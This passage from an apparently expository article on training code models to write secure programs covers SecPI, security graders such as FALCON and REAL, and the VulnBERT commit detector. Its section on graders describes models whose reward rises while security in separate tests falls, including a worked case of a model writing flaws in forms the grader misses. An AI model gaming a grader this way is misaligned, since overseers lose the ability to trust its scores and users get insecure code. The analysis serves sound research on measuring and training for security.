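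SecPI mainly teaches a model to look for possible vulnerabilities as it programs, rather than teaching it specific repairs. A stronger model is told to list the CWE classes that might apply to each programming task and check each one as it solves the task. QwQ 32B then learns from this reasoning without seeing the instructions. When the training data included all classes, QwQ 32B's share of correct and secure programs on CWEval rose from 48.2% to 62.2%. The method worked much less well when the instructions named the relevant classes, because the stronger model no longer searched for them and its reasoning gave QwQ 32B no example of how to do so.

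QwQ 32B's pretraining data probably described both groups of flaws, so what carried over may be the habit of checking for known dangers. That habit is valuable because agents often recognise flaws in their own code only when asked. However, we can infer little from the result about flaws that nobody has described. No benchmark can measure those, because somebody has to understand a flaw before writing a test for it.

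### When the score improves more than the code

Training against a grader changes which flaws remain. Suppose that a model writes 100 flaws, of which the grader can detect 70. Training could reduce the detectable flaws by 90% in two ways:

| | Detectable | Undetectable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| The model stops making 63 of the flaws | 7 | 30 | 37 |
| The model stops making 42 and writes 21 in a form the grader misses | 7 | 51 | 58 |

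The grader reports the same success in both cases. In the first, undetectable flaws make up 81% of those left, only because training removed detectable ones. In the second, they make up 88%, and there are more of them than before training. The length check with the wrong limit of 65, which a simple analyser would accept, is an example of the second case.

Le and colleagues compared six security rewards in an experiment with two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. Half of each reward came from functional tests and half from the security signal. Besides FALCON and REAL, they used SecCodePRM, a model trained to score the security of code. The table shows the share of programs that worked and were secure in separate tests after training:

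| Security signal | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Every model's reward rose steadily during training, but when the 3B model trained with only REAL or only SecCodePRM, its results in the separate tests eventually fell. Combining the two didn't help, perhaps because neither runs the program and they miss some of the same flaws.

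The same team found a similar gap without any training. GPT-5.4 mini revised its code over five rounds, using feedback from one signal at a time:

| Feedback | Gain according to the signal | Gain in separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| CodeQL | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| AI review of the source code | 16.0 points | 0 points |
| AI-written tests with expected results | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

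These experiments show that a grader's score can improve without security improving. The totals don't show which flaws remained, so they are only indirect evidence that the remaining flaws were kinds the grader misses. The comparison may also make FALCON look better than it is, because the separate tests on CWEval likewise run attacks for known CWE classes. Both the grader and these tests could miss a flaw outside those classes.

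### Detectors that judge each commit

A detector can also warn about a risky change on the day a developer makes it. Qu's VulnBERT combines a language model for code with 51 hand-written features, such as whether a change raises a reference count without lowering one. Qu trained it on Linux data up to 2023 and tested it on data from 2024. VulnBERT flagged 92.2% of the commits that had introduced a bug and 1.2% of the others. The language model alone flagged 48% of those other commits.

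Qu reports that 98.7% of the warnings were correct, so about half of the commits in the test must have introduced a bug. With the same error rates, about 90% of the warnings would be correct if one commit in ten introduced a bug, and about 44% if one in a hundred did.

A bigger limitation is that the test counts only bugs that people have found. If the test bugs entered the code in 2024, people had found them all by January 2026, when Qu's data end. A commit with a bug that will stay hidden for ten years would count as harmless.

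The low rate of false alarms suggests that VulnBERT misses most hidden bugs. Suppose 5% of the commits presumed harmless contain an undiscovered bug. VulnBERT flagged only 1.2% of all commits presumed harmless, so even if every warning pointed to a real bug, it would have caught only 24% of the hidden ones (1.2/5).

VulnBERT rated the commit that caused the netfilter leak as high risk, but this doesn't prove that it can catch new bugs, because the commit dates from 2006 and may have been in the training data. Qu also warns that VulnBERT can't catch logic errors that leave no trace in the form of the code, and that it has trouble with bugs that span several files.

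### Which flaws these signals reach

The signals work best for known classes of flaw whose effects a computer can trigger and recognise quickly, such as the missing length check and SQL injection. A trainer can test for these flaws thousands of times a day without waiting for users to run the code.

Design errors are harder to catch, because a grader has to know what the program should do. A simple test could have caught OpenClaw's mistake with the empty list of permitted users, but only if someone had already decided that an empty list should block everyone.

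Flaws that depend on rare interactions are slow to test for. The netfilter leak takes an average of 20 minutes to appear, so a grader would need to stress test each attempt for about an hour to have a 95% chance of triggering it. Preference learning has a related weakness. Chen and colleagues' method did poorly on flaws in which the unsafe decision and its effect are far apart, such as using memory after the program has freed it.

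Trainers have no exploit to run and no examples to learn from when a kind of flaw is unknown. FALCON's 21 rules come from existing CWE entries, and a program that breaks none of them earns the full security reward, even if it contains an unknown kind of flaw. Trainers still have to wait for someone to discover the first flaw of a new kind. They can then write a test for it and apply that test to all later code, so they need one discovery per kind of flaw rather than one per flaw.
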